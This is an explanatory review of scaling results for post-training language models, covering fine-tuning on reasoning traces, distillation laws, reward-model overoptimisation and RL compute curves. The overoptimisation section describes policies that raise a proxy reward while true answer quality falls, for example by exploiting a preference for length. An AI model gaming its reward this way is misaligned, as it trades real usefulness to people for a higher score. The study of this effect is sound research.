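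This explains how a small, well-chosen set can improve a model greatly without revealing any scaling law. Learning a format gives a large gain, but only once. In these runs, accuracy levelled off when the model could reproduce its training traces almost perfectly. Loss on unseen traces was still rising at that point, so a law fitted to that loss would have favoured the worse training plan. More repetition sometimes lowered accuracy, as with the smaller Qwen3-4B, which peaked at 29% after 8 passes and fell to 12% after 128.

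More traces can still help if they are good enough. With 16 passes, going from 400 to 1,600 traces raised Olmo3-7B's average from 26.1% to 35.5% when an 8-billion-parameter model wrote the traces, but only from 20.6% to 20.8% when a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote them. A single exponent for the number of traces would hide this difference. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) also concludes that the structure and quality of traces matter more than their number, and cites cases in which adding data lowered performance.

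The gains shrink at larger scales. In *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026), raising the number of traces from 16,500 to 88,900 took Llama-3.1-8B from 71.8% to 79.7% on five benchmarks. DeepSeek-Math-7B, which started higher, went from 77.9% to 80.6%. The last two increases in data added 0.3 and 0.4 points for Llama, and 0.5 and 0.1 for DeepSeek-Math. These gains could be noise, since there was only one run per size. The curves are compatible with a power law approaching a ceiling and with several other shapes, and nobody used them to predict a larger run.

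Counting traces also understates the compute needed to train on them. In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) note that reasoning traces are 5 to 20 times as long as ordinary answers, so the same compute could train a larger model on ordinary answers. They had one teacher model answer the same prompts with its reasoning mode on and off. At equal compute, training on traces was the better choice only for open-ended tasks and only for models with at least 7 billion parameters.

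### Distillation from a stronger model

Training on another model's traces is one form of distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher. In an older form, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token at each position in a text, which gives it more information than learning only which token came next. Researchers still measure the student's loss on ordinary text, and the resulting scaling law is close to a pretraining law.

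Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. They fitted a formula of the form

L_S = L_T + g · (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

Here L_S and L_T are the student's and teacher's losses, N is the student's size and D is the number of tokens it learns from. The last factor has the same form as the Chinchilla formula, so with unlimited size and data the student's loss approaches the teacher's. The factor g depends on how good the teacher is relative to what the student could have learned without it, and grows as the teacher improves. The formula fitted the observed losses to within about 1%, including when the researchers extrapolated from weaker students to stronger ones.

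A better teacher has a lower loss, L_T, but raises g because its probabilities are harder for the student to match. Beyond some point, g rises by more than L_T falls and the student gets worse, which researchers call the capacity gap. The teacher's size and training data affected the student only through L_T.

With enough compute or tokens, a student model trained by ordinary pretraining always caught up with a distilled one. Distillation was more efficient only below a compute or token threshold that rises with the student's size, and only if the teacher already existed or had other uses. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that these relationships apply to distillation on pretraining text. They do not predict how much a model gains from distillation on reasoning traces.

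A later method, on-policy distillation, has the student write its own answers while the teacher rates each token. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, tested it on mathematics with 25 pairs of Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. The teachers had been through RL with checkable answers and the students had not. For the best score G that a student reached during training, they fitted

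1 − G = 0.97 · N_S^(−0.30) · N_T^(0.27) · (1 − G_T)^(0.95)

where N_S and N_T are the sizes of student and teacher in billions of parameters, and G_T is the teacher's own score. The formula counts a teacher larger than the student as if it were the student's size. A student ten times larger makes half as many errors with the same teacher, and a student's errors are nearly proportional to its teacher's. The positive exponent on N_T means that, of two teachers with the same score, the smaller one is better.

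When Bao and colleagues left the largest student or the largest teacher out of the fit, the formula predicted the missing scores with a typical error of under one point, which is a good result for a measure based on solved problems. But the formula relates final scores to model size, using five sizes and one run per student-teacher pair. It does not predict how a run will improve with more compute. There is also little evidence for the teacher-size exponent. Among the original teachers, size and score rose together almost perfectly, so the researchers could separate their effects only by using five additional runs with weaker teachers.

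### Gold and proxy rewards

Unlike fine-tuning, RLHF relies on a reward model's score, which only predicts what people would prefer. To measure how wrong that prediction can be, researchers would need people to judge huge numbers of answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a model to judge them instead.

Their "gold" reward model had 6 billion parameters, and they treated its scores as the truth. It compared pairs of answers and marked the better one in each. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 such comparisons. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy alone and measured how the language model's gold score changed.

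Answers were improved either with RL, which changes the language model's parameters, or with best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers from the unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. The answer chosen from 10 was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The answer chosen from 100 was a sentence about a tornado, with a much higher proxy score (0.90) but a much lower gold score (−0.34).

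To compare amounts of optimisation, Gao and colleagues measured how far the model's answers had moved from those of the starting model, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer sampled from the optimised model, they divided its probability under that model by its probability under the starting model. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of these ratios, and it is 0 for identical models. For best-of-n, it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.4 for n = 10 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. For small changes to a model, KL grows as the square of the change, so they used its square root, d, as the distance.

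The gold score R, set to 0 at the start, followed a different formula for each method:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β·d)

RL: R(d) = d · (α − β·ln d)

In both formulas, α sets the initial gain per unit of distance, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The RL curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gold score is β times the distance. It returns to zero at e (about 2.7) times that distance. The RL formula cannot be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

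The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then accurately predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000. They chose the RL formula because it fitted and extrapolated better than the alternatives they tried.

### A worked curve

Suppose α = 0.3 and β = 0.1 in the RL formula, and the proxy score rises as 0.3·d. These values are illustrative, but Gao and colleagues found that proxy scores eventually grew roughly in proportion to d.

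| Distance d | KL divergence | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.20 | 0.65 |
| 7.4 | 55 | 2.22 | 0.74 |
| 12 | 144 | 3.60 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 256 | 4.80 | 0.36 |
| 20 | 400 | 6.00 | 0.01 |

The proxy score rises steadily throughout, but the gold score peaks at a distance of 7.4 and has lost almost all of its gain by 20. Without a penalty for drifting, KL grew roughly as the square of the number of RL steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. The gold score would therefore rise and fall in much the same way if plotted against training steps.

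Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were better in the training comparisons, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Larger reward models delayed the fall in the gold score. In RL, α could stay the same for every proxy size, while β decreased roughly linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count. In the worked example, lowering β from 0.10 to 0.08 moves the peak from a distance of 7.4 to 15.6 and raises it from 0.74 to 1.25. Forecasts are therefore fragile, since a 20% error in β would change the predicted peak score by about 70%. The logarithmic trend also cannot continue forever, because β would reach zero at some finite size and the gold score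 would never peak.

Using a larger language model changed the results little. The 6-billion-parameter model started with better answers than the 1.2-billion-parameter model and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A penalty on KL divergence, the usual safeguard, only had the same effect as stopping training early. It did not improve the gold score reached at any given KL divergence, although the researchers caution that this may depend on their training settings. KL divergences also can't be compared between methods, because RL reached a much higher KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain.

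Performance still rises and then falls with direct alignment methods, which train a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 judge how often the trained models' answers beat human-written ones. Gao and colleagues' RL formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL.

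### How much do more preferences help?

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons raised the gold score only beyond about 2,000 comparisons, and that the coefficients followed no clean trend. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) looked for such a trend. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached before overoptimisation began.

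This peak grew roughly as √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. The reasoning behind the formula is simple. Suppose the quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so at best they reveal which of those is the best, and the expected maximum of m draws from a bell curve grows as σ·√(2 ln m). Moving a limited distance from the starting model imposes a separate limit of σ·√(2K), where K is the KL divergence. The smaller limit applies, which gives

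gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Moving further than about ln(pM) cannot add anything that the comparisons support, and it risks overoptimisation.

Under this formula, each time the data is multiplied by the same factor, the gain is smaller. A 500-fold increase from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(ln M) from 2.53 to 3.55. Another 500-fold increase, to 150 million, raises it to 4.34, a gain about three quarters as large.

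For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, compared with 99.0% for ln M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Growth as fast as √M is clearly inconsistent with the data, but √(ln M) and ln M fit too similarly to tell apart for this proxy. With the larger proxies and noise-free labels, √(ln M) was a significantly better fit. The comparison did not include a power law approaching a ceiling, the form used for pretraining, so such a curve might fit equally well. Aouad and colleagues also tested a mathematical idealisation of RL, which reweights existing answers, and got similar results. They did not train a language model against the proxies or use human labels.

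### RLHF on benchmarks

Studies with a gold model isolate the proxy's errors, but developers care about how well models perform tasks. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained more than 20 GLM4 models with 9, 32 or 200 billion parameters. They trained their reward models on people's preferences and on labels marking mathematics and coding answers as right or wrong. During RL, the reward rose steadily over more than 200,000 training prompts, but scores on mathematics and coding benchmarks improved quickly at first and then hardly moved.

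Other uses of compute also gave small returns. Before RL, the 9-billion-parameter model averaged 50.7% on five benchmarks. Training it with PPO, a standard RL method, and a 9-billion-parameter reward model raised the average to 52.3% with 4 sampled answers per prompt and 53.0% with 16. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the averages were 53.5% and 53.6%. Sampling four times as many answers therefore added 0.7 points with the smaller reward model and 0.1 with the larger one, and the paper doesn't estimate how much scores vary between repeated runs.

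Larger language models gained less: with the 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on reasoning tasks fell from 4.4% for the smallest language model to 1.9% for the largest. Hou and colleagues call this inverse scaling, but their comparison does not adjust for larger models having fewer errors to remove at the start. They fitted no formula, so the study supports a pattern of early gains followed by a plateau but does not show where the plateau would be for another training recipe.

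The choice of prompts can matter more than their number. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), raising the share of newly collected prompts from 10% to 20% or 50% lowered overall performance. The study attributes this to a scarcity of good training prompts.

### Why the source of the reward matters

Fine-tuning and distillation on text follow power laws when researchers measure next-token loss, which is also what training lowers. Extra optimisation can overfit a small dataset, but more text from the same source corrects this. No comparable law exists yet for fine-tuning on reasoning traces, measured by solved problems. RLHF also gives a regular curve, but answer quality rises and then falls along it, because the reward model's score, which training raises, diverges from quality as the model moves away from the answers on which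 the reward model was trained. More compute alone moves the model further along this curve. Only a better reward model moves the peak, and more preference data does so slowly.

The hump can appear even on tasks with exact answers. Bao and colleagues used only mathematics problems with known answers, but they based the student's reward on the teacher's token probabilities. They measured distance as the square root of KL divergence, as Gao and colleagues did, but averaged the divergence over tokens instead of taking it over whole answers. Accuracy at first rose almost linearly with this distance, then rose more slowly, levelled off or fell, depending on the pair of models. Wherever accuracy fell, the teacher-based reward kept rising. Using a program to check the final answer removes this source of error, although the program can have loopholes of its own.

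## How does performance grow with compute in a reinforcement learning run?

In the largest openly documented experiments on RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model's pass rate follows an S-shaped curve and levels off well short of 100%, at a height that depends on the training recipe. Companies with much larger budgets have instead published charts in which scores are still rising linearly with the logarithm of training time. Many of the choices that determine how high a run gets are small details of a single training step, so this section describes that step first.

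### One training step

In the standard setup of Khatri and colleagues, the model writes 16 solutions to each problem. A program checks only the final answers, using algebra software to match equal values written differently, such as 2/4 and 0.5.

An answer's "advantage" is its reward minus the average reward for its group. GRPO also divides this difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which gives rare successes more weight. In a group of 16 answers, a right answer has an advantage of 1.7 if four answers are right, and 3.9 if it is the only right one.

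The sign of the advantage determines whether the update makes an answer's tokens more or less likely. The size of the change also depends on the ratio of the token's probability under the current model to its probability under the model that wrote the answer. The two models differ because generation is slow, so some processors keep writing answers while others update the model. The model may have been updated up to eight times before an answer is used for training. If a token's probability was 0.10 when it was written and is 0.12 now, the ratio is 1.2.

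Extreme ratios make training unstable, so recipes limit them in different ways. In DAPO, a common variant of GRPO, a token in a good answer stops contributing once its ratio passes a threshold, which Khatri and colleagues set at 1.26. A token with a probability of 1% can therefore rise to only about 1.26% before that answer stops raising it. CISPO, a method from the Chinese company MiniMax, caps the weight given to the ratio but lets the token keep contributing.

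A company can run the same loop on a much larger scale. *MAI-Thinking-1*, Microsoft AI's technical report on its first in-house reasoning model, describes groups of 128 answers to each problem. To avoid wasting full groups on problems that are too easy or too hard to teach it much, the model first writes 16 trial answers. It writes the full group only if between 5% and 80% of the trial answers earn a reward. The problem is then used in training only if the success rate in the full group is between 10% and 80%.

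### The 100,000-GPU-hour run

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200 processors looking for an RL recipe whose progress they could predict. They first fine-tuned their main model, which has 8 billion parameters, on 32 billion tokens of reasoning traces, so their RL curves do not start from a raw pretrained model.

The researchers first compared individual design choices in runs of 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. They then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and tested its parts in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Finally, they trained for 30,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours with larger batches, longer answers or a larger model. On the 80 GPUs they used for a run, 4,000 GPU-hours takes about two days and 100,000 takes 52 days.

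The largest run made 7,400 updates with 2,048 answers each, or about 15 million answers in total. A sigmoid fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours had a ceiling of 0.645 on the 1,000 held-out mathematics problems, and the pass rates measured up to 100,000 GPU-hours lay close to the extrapolated curve. Refitting the sigmoid to the whole run raised the ceiling to 0.655, a change within the error margin of 0.02.

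The curve was already flattening when the fit ended. If the run started from a pass rate between 0.3 and 0.4, the published constants imply a gain of only 1.2 to 1.6 points between 50,000 and 100,000 GPU-hours, which is less than the error margin. If the curve had kept its midpoint slope, doubling the compute would have added 7 to 10 points, so the result does rule out growth at that earlier rate.

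A second long run trained Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its sub-networks (about 17 billion parameters) for each token. The researchers fitted its curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and continued training to 45,000, and the measurements again followed the prediction. Scout had made about 90% of its eventual gain when the fit ended, compared with 93% for the smaller model, so this was a slightly harder test.

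### What moved the ceiling

Rounding had the most striking effect. The processors that generate answers and those that update the model run different software, so they compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, even with identical parameters. These differences distort the update through the ratio described above. When Khatri and colleagues used 32-bit numbers in the model's last layer, which produces the token probabilities, the fitted ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61.

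At Microsoft AI, too, small numerical differences sometimes accumulated until a run broke down. The company chose a 16-bit format for both generation and updating, which gave smaller discrepancies than the lower-precision formats it tried. It also records which experts handled each token during generation and reuses those assignments in the update.

Changing the loss from DAPO to CISPO or GSPO also raised the ceiling by a large margin. GSPO computes one ratio for a whole answer instead of one per token. With DAPO, the ceiling rose as the researchers loosened the clipping threshold, then fell when they loosened it too far. CISPO gave much the same results whether they capped the weight at 4, 5 or 8.

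Among the longer runs, the ceiling was higher with larger batches, longer answers and a larger model. Khatri and colleagues fitted the values in the first three numeric columns below, and the last column follows from the sigmoid formula.

| Run | Midpoint (GPU-hours) | Exponent B | Ceiling | Share of total gain made by 16,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ScaleRL (768 answers per update) | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 | 97% |
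| 512 answers per update | 2,818 | 1.77 | 0.605 | 96% |
| 2,048 answers per update | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 | 66% |
| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens, instead of 14,000 | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 | 66% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 | 90% |

Scout's advantage of 0.10 is far larger than the error margin, and Scout matched the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. The gains of 0.035 from larger batches and longer answers also exceed the margin, but by less, and they are less certain because each comes from one run and the margin is based on only three runs.

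Other choices mainly changed how fast the model approached its ceiling. One was PipelineRL, the method mentioned earlier in which the trainer immediately sends each new version of the model to the generating processors, which use it even to finish half-written answers. In the older arrangement, the trainer makes eight updates from one large set of answers, so the last updates use answers from an outdated version of the model. Results were similar whether advantages were divided by the standard deviation of the group, by that of the whole batch, or not at all.

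The number of answers per problem also mattered little when the total batch stayed the same. With 8, 16, 24 and 32 answers, the ceilings were 0.585, 0.610, 0.590 and 0.595. The gap between the first two is slightly larger than the error margin, but the ceilings show no trend, so chance is the most likely explanation.

The line between choices that affect the ceiling and choices that affect speed is less clear than the paper's summary suggests. The summary lists the handling of stale answers and the selection of problems among the choices that leave the ceiling nearly unchanged. But according to an appendix, PipelineRL does shift the ceiling, and in the short runs two changes to problem selection appeared to raise it. One left out problems whose 16 answers all had the same reward, and the other permanently dropped problems once the model succeeded in at least 90% of its attempts at them.

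### Why the effects shrank in the full recipe

Khatri and colleagues then tested ScaleRL's components in seven leave-one-out runs of 16,000 GPU-hours each, returning one component to its original setting in each run. The ceilings of these runs and the full recipe were all within 0.02 of one another. Removing the precision fix, which had earlier seemed to be worth nine points, made little difference for the 8-billion-parameter model. Going back to DAPO's loss left the ceiling about the same but lowered the exponent from 2.01 to 1.77, so the model learned more slowly.

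This is partly because the components overlap. The precision fix reduces errors in the ratios. DAPO is sensitive to those errors because a small one can push a token past the clipping threshold, which stops the token from contributing to the gradient. CISPO keeps that token's contribution, so it benefits less from exact ratios. Either the precision fix or CISPO prevents much of the damage on its own, so removing only one of them does little harm.

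Instability in the original runs probably explains more. The baseline recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of its answers were hitting the length limit. Variants lasted about 5,000 GPU-hours with a better clipping threshold, 6,000 with the precision fix and 7,000 with CISPO. A sigmoid fitted to a run that is close to becoming unstable will have a low ceiling, because the pass rate is already flattening for reasons unrelated to how much the model could learn. Some of the ceiling gains in the short runs may therefore have come from greater stability.

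The researchers still keep every component, since one that is redundant in one setting can matter in another. For example, removing the precision fix from the Scout run hurt performance. GSPO, which had done almost as well as CISPO in short runs, sometimes diverged midway. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint worked for the smaller model, but with Scout the instability returned each time.

Adding up the gains from separate comparisons would therefore be a mistake, as would attributing a ceiling to one setting. The leave-one-out runs did not vary batch size, answer length or model size. Increasing each of these raised the ceiling of an already stable recipe, and each increase requires more compute per update.

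### Why an early lead can disappear

Because of that extra compute, the setting that eventually performs better can trail for a long time. Suppose two models start from a pass rate of 0.35, one trained with the standard batch and the other with 2,048 answers per update. According to the constants in the table, the standard run would be at 0.55 after 5,000 GPU-hours, and the large-batch run at 0.41. The standard run would still lead by six points after 16,000 GPU-hours. The large-batch run would overtake it at about 34,000 GPU-hours and lead by nearly three points at 100,000.

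Larger batches make each update less noisy, since it averages over more answers, but they allow fewer updates per GPU-hour. Early in a run, almost any reasonable update improves the model, so more updates are better. Later, the remaining improvements are harder to detect in the noise, so larger batches become more useful.

Long answers take time to generate, and a model rarely benefits from 30,000 tokens of reasoning early in training. The problems that need such long reasoning remain unsolved until late in the run. Microsoft AI saves some of the early generation time by starting with a limit of 8,000 tokens per answer and doubling it in stages to 128,000.

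Khatri and colleagues recommend choosing recipes first by their fitted ceiling and then by their speed. This requires a run long enough to estimate the ceiling. At 5,000 GPU-hours, the large-batch run would have made only about a fifth of its eventual gain, and curves with many different ceilings would fit the data. The researchers typically fitted each curve to the first half of the compute they intended to use, so a comparison still takes about half the compute of full runs.

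The researchers also tested whether entropy could serve as a warning sign that takes less compute to obtain. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and some earlier work used it to predict how much improvement an RL run had left. In these experiments, entropy fell in every run. At any given step, it was almost the same for the large and standard batches, although the large-batch model did much better on benchmarks.

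The share of answers cut off at the length limit was more informative. At the standard batch size, once this share reached 10% to 15%, the run usually went on to collapse and did not recover. With ScaleRL, the share stayed below 5% for more than 90% of the smaller model's training and below 2% throughout Scout's.

### The same test on public benchmarks

Forecasting is easiest on held-out problems from the same source as the training problems. Cheng and colleagues tried to forecast benchmark scores instead, extending the two runs described earlier from step 200 to step 350. One run used 48,000 mathematics problems, and the other added 5,000 coding problems. Each run produced 8,192 answers per step, or about 1.6 million by step 200, where the fits ended.

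The table gives the two formulas' predictions for AIME 2024, calculated from the published constants, assuming the fits ended at about 4,200 GPU-hours.

| Run | Formula | End of the fit | Twice the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only | Straight line | 34% | 38% |
| Mathematics only | Sigmoid | 34% | 35% |
| Mathematics and code | Straight line | 45% | 52% |
| Mathematics and code | Sigmoid | 44% | 46% |

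The researchers could not have told from the fits that the mathematics-only run would stay closer to the straight line while the other run levelled off. Both AIME 2024 sigmoids had midpoints of a little over 800 GPU-hours, and both predicted that the model would soon stop improving. For the mathematics-only run, the straight line passes the sigmoid's ceiling of 36% at about 5,700 GPU-hours. If the AIME 2024 scores behaved like the run as a whole, the model later scored above the ceiling fitted to its earlier scores.

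Each set of problems had only one run, so the difference between them could be due to chance. The difference also doesn't necessarily mean the sigmoid is wrong in general, since a run can have a higher ceiling than its early scores suggest. But it does show that a close fit up to step 200 was not enough to tell whether the next 150 steps would bring much improvement.

Forecasts may have been less reliable for coding than for mathematics because coding scores changed so little. Scores on LiveCodeBench rose from 29% to only 35% in one run and 37% in the other, so random variation made up a larger part of the curve. This explanation fits planning less well, because scores on ACPBench, a test of reasoning about actions and plans, rose from 54% to 66% and 72%, and the forecasts were still unreliable. Cheng and colleagues attribute the problem to noisy training. They also caution that the average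 over the five benchmarks was smoother than some of the individual curves, so an accurate forecast of the average does not mean that the score on any one benchmark is predictable.

### The companies' curves

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described the pretraining law in 2020 with Kaplan and others. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which Fortune (2026) dates to 13 February, Amodei said, "We're seeing the same scaling in RL that we saw for pre-training." He said other companies had reported that scores on mathematics contests rise log-linearly with training time, and that Anthropic sees this on a wide variety of RL tasks.

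The claim that RL improves steadily and predictably with compute agrees with what other companies have published. But the equation can't be the same as pretraining's, because each tenfold increase in compute brings an equal gain on a log-linear curve and a smaller gain than the last on pretraining's power law.

*Introducing Muse Spark*, Meta's April 2026 post about a new reasoning model, contains the clearest example of performance growing with compute in a reinforcement learning run. On the training problems, both pass@1 and pass@16 rise log-linearly with the number of RL steps. Accuracy also grows smoothly on tasks the model did not see in training, which is stronger evidence because memorisation cannot easily explain it.

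However, training steps are a poor measure of compute here. Meta penalises long reasoning during training, which produced three phases on some tests, including AIME. The model first improved by thinking for longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and then lengthened its answers again. The compute needed for each step probably rose, fell and rose again too, so a trend that is straight when plotted against steps may not be straight when plotted against compute.

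Microsoft AI describes performance in its RL training as climbing log-linearly over many thousands of steps. It trained separate specialist models for science and mathematics, for software and tool use, and for helpfulness and safety. It shows pass@1 rising on AIME 2025, a hard subset of LiveCodeBench, and SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Each point in the science and mathematics charts is an average over three neighbouring checkpoints, which smooths out some of the variation.

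The finished model scores 97.0% on AIME 2025 and 73.5% on SWE-bench Verified. The company merged the specialists by fine-tuning one model on their answers and then gave it a last, lighter round of RL, so these scores are not the end points of the curves. The AIME 2025 score can rise by only three more points, whatever the slope was during training.

The training run behind the gains in science and mathematics was also interrupted. Early versions of the training system sometimes collapsed, which a more detailed chart shows as sudden drops. To recover, Microsoft AI used what it calls self-distillation. It collected about a million reasoning traces the model had generated during RL, fine-tuned a fresh copy of the pretrained model on them, and resumed RL from there.

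Traces from very early in training set the model back, while traces from the last checkpoint alone left it less able to improve afterwards, perhaps because they were too similar to one another. The company used the same procedure to transfer its progress to newer and better pretrained models as they became available.

This history may help explain why the companies report straight lines where Khatri and colleagues found sigmoids. With an exponent of 1.7, as in several of the runs above, the nearly straight middle of a sigmoid, from 20% to 80% of the total gain, covers only about a fivefold increase in compute. The companies' models may follow gentler curves, or the charts may end before the curves flatten. A line can also stay straight because the recipe improves along the way.

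As performance rose, Microsoft AI raised the limit on answer length sixteenfold, dropped its penalty for long answers at the last stage and replaced the underlying model. It also used more than 5 million problems, about a hundred times as many as in the ScaleRL experiments. In those experiments, longer answers and a larger model raised the performance ceiling. If Microsoft's changes had similar effects, each could have started a new curve as the previous one flattened, and the overall line would be a series of such curves. Extending it would take further improvements to the recipe as well as more compute.

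Outsiders cannot test this explanation without absolute figures for compute. The text of Meta's post gives neither the compute spent on RL nor the size of the model. Microsoft AI says its largest RL job ran on 4,864 chips, of which 4,096 generated answers and 768 updated the model, but not how many days the job lasted. One day on that many chips is about 117,000 chip-hours, more than the longest run of Khatri and colleagues, and the chips were of a newer type. Neither company publishes fitted constants or a forecast made before the run to compare with the outcome.

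Failed runs are the other large omission. Meta calls large-scale RL notoriously prone to instability and describes its new system as smooth and predictable, but doesn't say how many runs it abandoned. The open experiments suggest that this number could matter. When Khatri and colleagues extended runs of several well-known recipes, the predictions held for the stable ones, but a GRPO recipe modelled on DeepSeek's broke down after about 6,000 GPU-hours.

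A collapse can also waste compute spent well before scores drop. Microsoft AI found that going back to a checkpoint from before the drop often did not help, because the fault had entered the model's parameters many steps earlier.

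## How do model size and pretraining change the gains from reinforcement learning?

Finding out whether the same RL compute would do more for a larger model, or for one pretrained on more text, requires comparing RL curves across models. Two groups have done this by running RL on families of models. In both studies, models that were better before RL usually finished higher and also gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute. The higher finish is well supported, but the faster gain depends partly on how the researchers measured it.

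### Seven sizes of one model

In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026) used the open Qwen2.5 models, which share one architecture and come in seven sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each main run used GRPO and made one pass of roughly 100 updates through about 53,000 mathematics problems, sorted from easy to hard. They ran every configuration three times, on both the base and instruction-tuned models.

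What they call "test loss" is an error rate:

L = 1 − R/Rmax

Here R is the number of correct answers on 500 held-out problems and Rmax is 500. A model that solves 200 of them has a test loss of 0.6. They fitted

log L = −k(N) · log X + E(N)

where N is the number of parameters and X is either the compute spent on RL or the number of training problems. For a given model this is a power law in X. The exponent k grows with size towards a limit:

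k(N) = Kmax / (1 + N0/N)

A model with N0 parameters has half the limiting exponent, Kmax. For the base models and compute, a fit to the early part of the runs gave Kmax = 0.135 and N0 = 13.1 billion. The two middle columns below are calculated from these constants, and the last column shows the measured average.

| Parameters | Exponent k | Errors left after ten times the RL compute | Test loss at the end of training |
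|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.005 | 99% | 0.942 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.014 | 97% | 0.913 |
| 3 billion | 0.025 | 94% | 0.858 |
| 7 billion | 0.047 | 90% | 0.715 |
| 14 billion | 0.070 | 85% | 0.605 |
| 32 billion | 0.096 | 80% | 0.494 |
| 72 billion | 0.114 | 77% | 0.436 |

Even an infinitely large model would keep 73% of its errors after a tenfold increase in RL compute. Halving the errors would take about 430 times the RL compute for the 72-billion-parameter model and about 2.5 million times for the 7-billion-parameter model.

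To test the formula, Tan and colleagues refitted it to the six smaller models, leaving out the 72-billion-parameter one. This gave Kmax = 0.152 and N0 = 17.4 billion, which implies an exponent of 0.122 for the largest model. The fit that included that model's early training gives 0.114, so the prediction was about 7% too high, a good result for an extrapolation to more than twice the size. But the formula predicts only the slope of the line, and the paper offers none for E(N), which sets its height, so one cannot predict the larger model's score from the smaller models alone.

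The evidence that k levels off is weaker, because only one of the seven models is larger than 32 billion parameters and the Qwen2.5 family ends at 72 billion. The final scores are consistent with this levelling-off. Among the instruction-tuned models, going from 32 billion to 72 billion parameters lowered the test loss only from 0.458 to 0.432, and repeated runs had a standard deviation of 0.013 to 0.014. At small budgets, the 32-billion-parameter model outperformed the 72-billion-parameter model at equal compute, because a smaller model can make more updates for the same number of operations.

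The same formula fitted runs on Meta's Llama 3 models, but with lower exponents. The exponent k was 0.077 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 0.103 for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 of about the same size. Tan and colleagues take the shared form as evidence that the optimisation process governs the scaling, whatever the architecture. But the exponents differ between models of about the same size, so something other than parameter count also matters, and pretraining is an obvious candidate.

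### Do larger models learn faster?

Measuring progress by the proportional drop in errors makes weak models seem to learn slowly. A model that goes from solving 5% of problems to solving 10% has doubled its successes, but its error rate has fallen only from 95% to 90%. That is about half the proportional reduction of a model that goes from solving 50% to solving 55%.

Doubling a low pass rate and halving a low error rate both roughly double the odds of success, meaning the pass rate p divided by the error rate. If the error rate falls with exponent k as compute grows, the odds at that point rise with exponent k/p. Dividing each k in the table by the model's final pass rate gives values between 0.16 and 0.20 for every model from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, although k varies eightfold. At the end of training, ten times the compute would therefore multiply the odds by 1.4 to 1.6 for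 these models. Only the smallest model falls well below this range, at about 1.2.

Larger models may have what Tan and colleagues call higher learning efficiency mostly because they already solve more problems when training starts. They still finish with far fewer errors, but the evidence that they learn faster apart from this head start is weak. Tan and colleagues also warn that their constants depend on the difficulty of the problem set and are hard to generalize.

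### Repeated problems and other subjects

Tan and colleagues also tested whether RL needs many different problems. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on progressively smaller sets of problems, keeping the total number shown, including repeats, constant. Showing each problem up to 25 times did no significant harm, so roughly 2,000 different problems worked about as well as 50,000. At 100 repetitions, with about 500 different problems, the model overfitted.

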